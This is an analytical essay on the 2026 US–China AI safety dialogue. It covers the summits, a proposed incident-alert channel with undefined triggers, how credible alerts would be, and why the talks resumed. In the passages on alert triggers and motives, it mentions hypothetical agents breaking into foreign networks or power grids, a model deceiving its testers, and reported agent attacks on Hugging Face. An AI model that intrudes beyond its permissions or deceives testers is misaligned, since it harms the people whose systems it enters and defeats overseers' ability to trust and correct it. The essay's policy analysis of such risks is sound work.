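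Days later the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), says it covers AI's "risks and benefits" and that the next round is in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry's account kept the old term. The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

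Bessent's November speech was the fullest American description of the dialogue's purpose. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

Six days later his government tightened its controls on Chinese AI by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Export controls had derailed the conversation in Geneva, but this time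 the summit went ahead despite protests from the Chinese ministries. In Shenzhen, according to Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control.

The summit added little that either government could be held to. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, but its account contains no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out. Bessent later described the unwritten understanding that people must always take part in military decisions. The governments would still have to decide which operations it covers and how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor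 compliance.

### Did the November round meet?

It is not clear whether the round of US–China AI talks planned for November 2026 took place, as no report of it or its results seems to have appeared by early December. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, gives 27 November as the confirmed date and seems to be the only source for it. Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin on 24 November (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*), still described the round as planned for that month.

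That silence is some evidence that the talks were postponed, because Beijing publicised comparable meetings quickly. When a new working group on farm trade met on 23 and 24 November, the Commerce Ministry announced it the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). But officials have more reason to keep talks on security incidents secret than talks on farm trade. The governments might also count the Shenzhen summit itself as the November exchange, since experts had told VOA to expect the talks around or during it. Either way, the dialogue had no published result from November.

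### An alert channel that has not defined an alert

The September agreement left open what the governments would report to each other. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would be a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

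Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo proposed the case of an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research.

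Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese company's network, reads some files and does no damage. Triolo's trigger would require an alert, but Chan's would not. If a model deceived its testers but never left the laboratory, only Sisson's category of unexpected behaviour would include it, although this is the case that matters most for misalignment. Officials can recognise that a hospital has closed without knowing what the AI system was trying to do. But they would need their scientists to agree on which behaviour is a warning sign before they could define dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory.

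A Chinese state-media account, Yuyuan Tantian, came close to stating the precondition claim after the September summit. Its commentary, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, argued that the two sides must first settle what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to a severe loss of control, because without a common definition there would be no basis for later coordination. It also called for rules on deadlines, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. The commentary demands agreement between governments, as Haas did, and does not mention agreement between scientists.

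The governments instead agreed to create the channel before they had defined an incident. They could promise cooperation without a shared definition, but they will need one before the channel can work. Yuyuan Tantian also saw that the channel could help to produce shared knowledge, because reports would supply the cases needed to learn how the risk is changing. The sulphur monitoring programme helped European governments in the same way, although its stations measured something that every government had already defined.

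Even a well-defined alert might not be believed. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. To use invented figures, suppose Chinese engineers find an American agent in a power grid, and Beijing thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington would call it an accident with probability 0.9 if it were one and, to avoid retaliation, with probability 0.7 if it were an attack. Washington's message would therefore raise Beijing's estimate that it was an accident only from 50 to 56 per cent. Suppose Washington also sent the agent's logs, and they matched the Chinese engineers' own records. If logs would match eight times in ten after an accident but only one time in ten after an attack, the estimate would rise to 91 per cent. But logs may reveal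 how the agent works, and Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

### Why the talks resumed

The change between Geneva and Washington has three plausible explanations: the scientists' views had converged, visible events had alarmed officials, or both leaders wanted calmer relations and AI talks were an easy way to show it. Each leads us to expect something different.

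| | Scientists converged | Events alarmed officials | Leaders wanted calm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After experts came to agree | Soon after an event | Around summits | Weeks after Mythos appeared, then at three summits |
| Who leads | Officials guided by scientists | Security officials | Trade or foreign policy officials | The heads of the trade teams |
| Subject | Loss of control, as experts describe it | The kind of event that caused alarm | Whatever both can announce | Incidents, testing, human control |
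| Sacrifice | Some limits | Limits on the feared capability | Almost none | None on AI development |

The best evidence for scientific convergence is the change in official Chinese language. In 2024 Chinese diplomats called the risk of runaway AI academic, and in 2026 Xi himself spoke of keeping AI under human control. China's AI regulator also raised loss of control two weeks before the Washington summit, according to Concordia AI. Chinese scientists had been giving that warning since 2023, so officials may well have taken the language from them. But this does not explain why the US went from indifference to negotiation within weeks. The US had also pressed the issue in Geneva, under a different president. Scientists in general had not converged either, since AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe still differed enormously.

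Alarm explains the timing much better. Officials gave it as their reason, and Sullivan, whose advice the administration had ignored for over a year, said that its attitude had changed in the past few weeks. Alarm also fits the choice of an incident channel, especially after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But Mythos frightened officials because of its power as a cyberweapon. Remler recalls that many Chinese technologists were impressed by it "to the point of despair", because they feared they might never catch up. So some of Beijing's alarm was probably about an American advantage. That kind of alarm is a reason to seek limits on a rival, but it isn't evidence of belief in a common danger. The idea of a channel was also older than Mythos, since Xi had favoured one at Woodside.

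The desire for calm best explains the form of the agreement. The leaders announced the AI talks together with measures on trade and military communications, and put trade negotiators in charge. According to The Straits Times' report on chip retaliation, Xi has reason to avoid a crisis before a Communist Party congress in 2027 that will decide on his next term. He also held back after the new American rules, and on 24 November China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals that chipmakers need. Trump's motive may be simpler. Chan thinks confidence in the American lead gives Trump more freedom to approve talks.

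But a wish for calm does not explain why the leaders chose AI. They had reached a trade truce in Busan in October 2025, and the AI talks did not follow until the next spring, after Mythos. Most likely, better relations made talks possible and alarm over Mythos put AI on the agenda. Scientists may have prepared Beijing to take loss of control more seriously, but there is little sign that their agreement led to the talks. This judgement relies heavily on what officials, mainly American ones, told journalists about their own motives.

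### How far the two governments have gone

By early December 2026 the two governments had reached the lowest grade of cooperation, which is talking. They had promised to notify each other of incidents, but there was no public sign that the channel was working. Bessent expected them to exchange test methods, but nobody had reported an exchange. As for limits, the Peru accord remained formally in place, and the understanding on military decisions was unwritten.

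Neither leader was preparing to accept limits on AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good", according to VOA. This does not strictly rule out a deal between two countries, but in September he had also been reluctant to add guardrails that might threaten American leadership. Beijing had dismissed the American companies' call for a slowdown as a way of holding China back. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow.

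The 2026 talks are therefore weak evidence about whether rivals can accept limits before their scientists agree. The two countries' scientists had not agreed on the size of the danger, and the governments did not accept limits, as the precondition claim predicts. But Trump's wish to keep the American lead and Beijing's fear of containment could also explain that outcome. A government that expects to win a race has reason to reject limits even if its scientists all recommend them.

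The next few months may show whether the two governments are discussing AI because they fear it or because they want calmer relations. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Relations were already worsening. HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白* (2026) reports that on 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using the chip and computing rules to suppress Chinese AI. If the truce collapses and the two governments still set up the incident channel, that would be good evidence that they fear the danger from AI itself. If the channel disappears along with the truce, the AI talks were probably part of the trade diplomacy.
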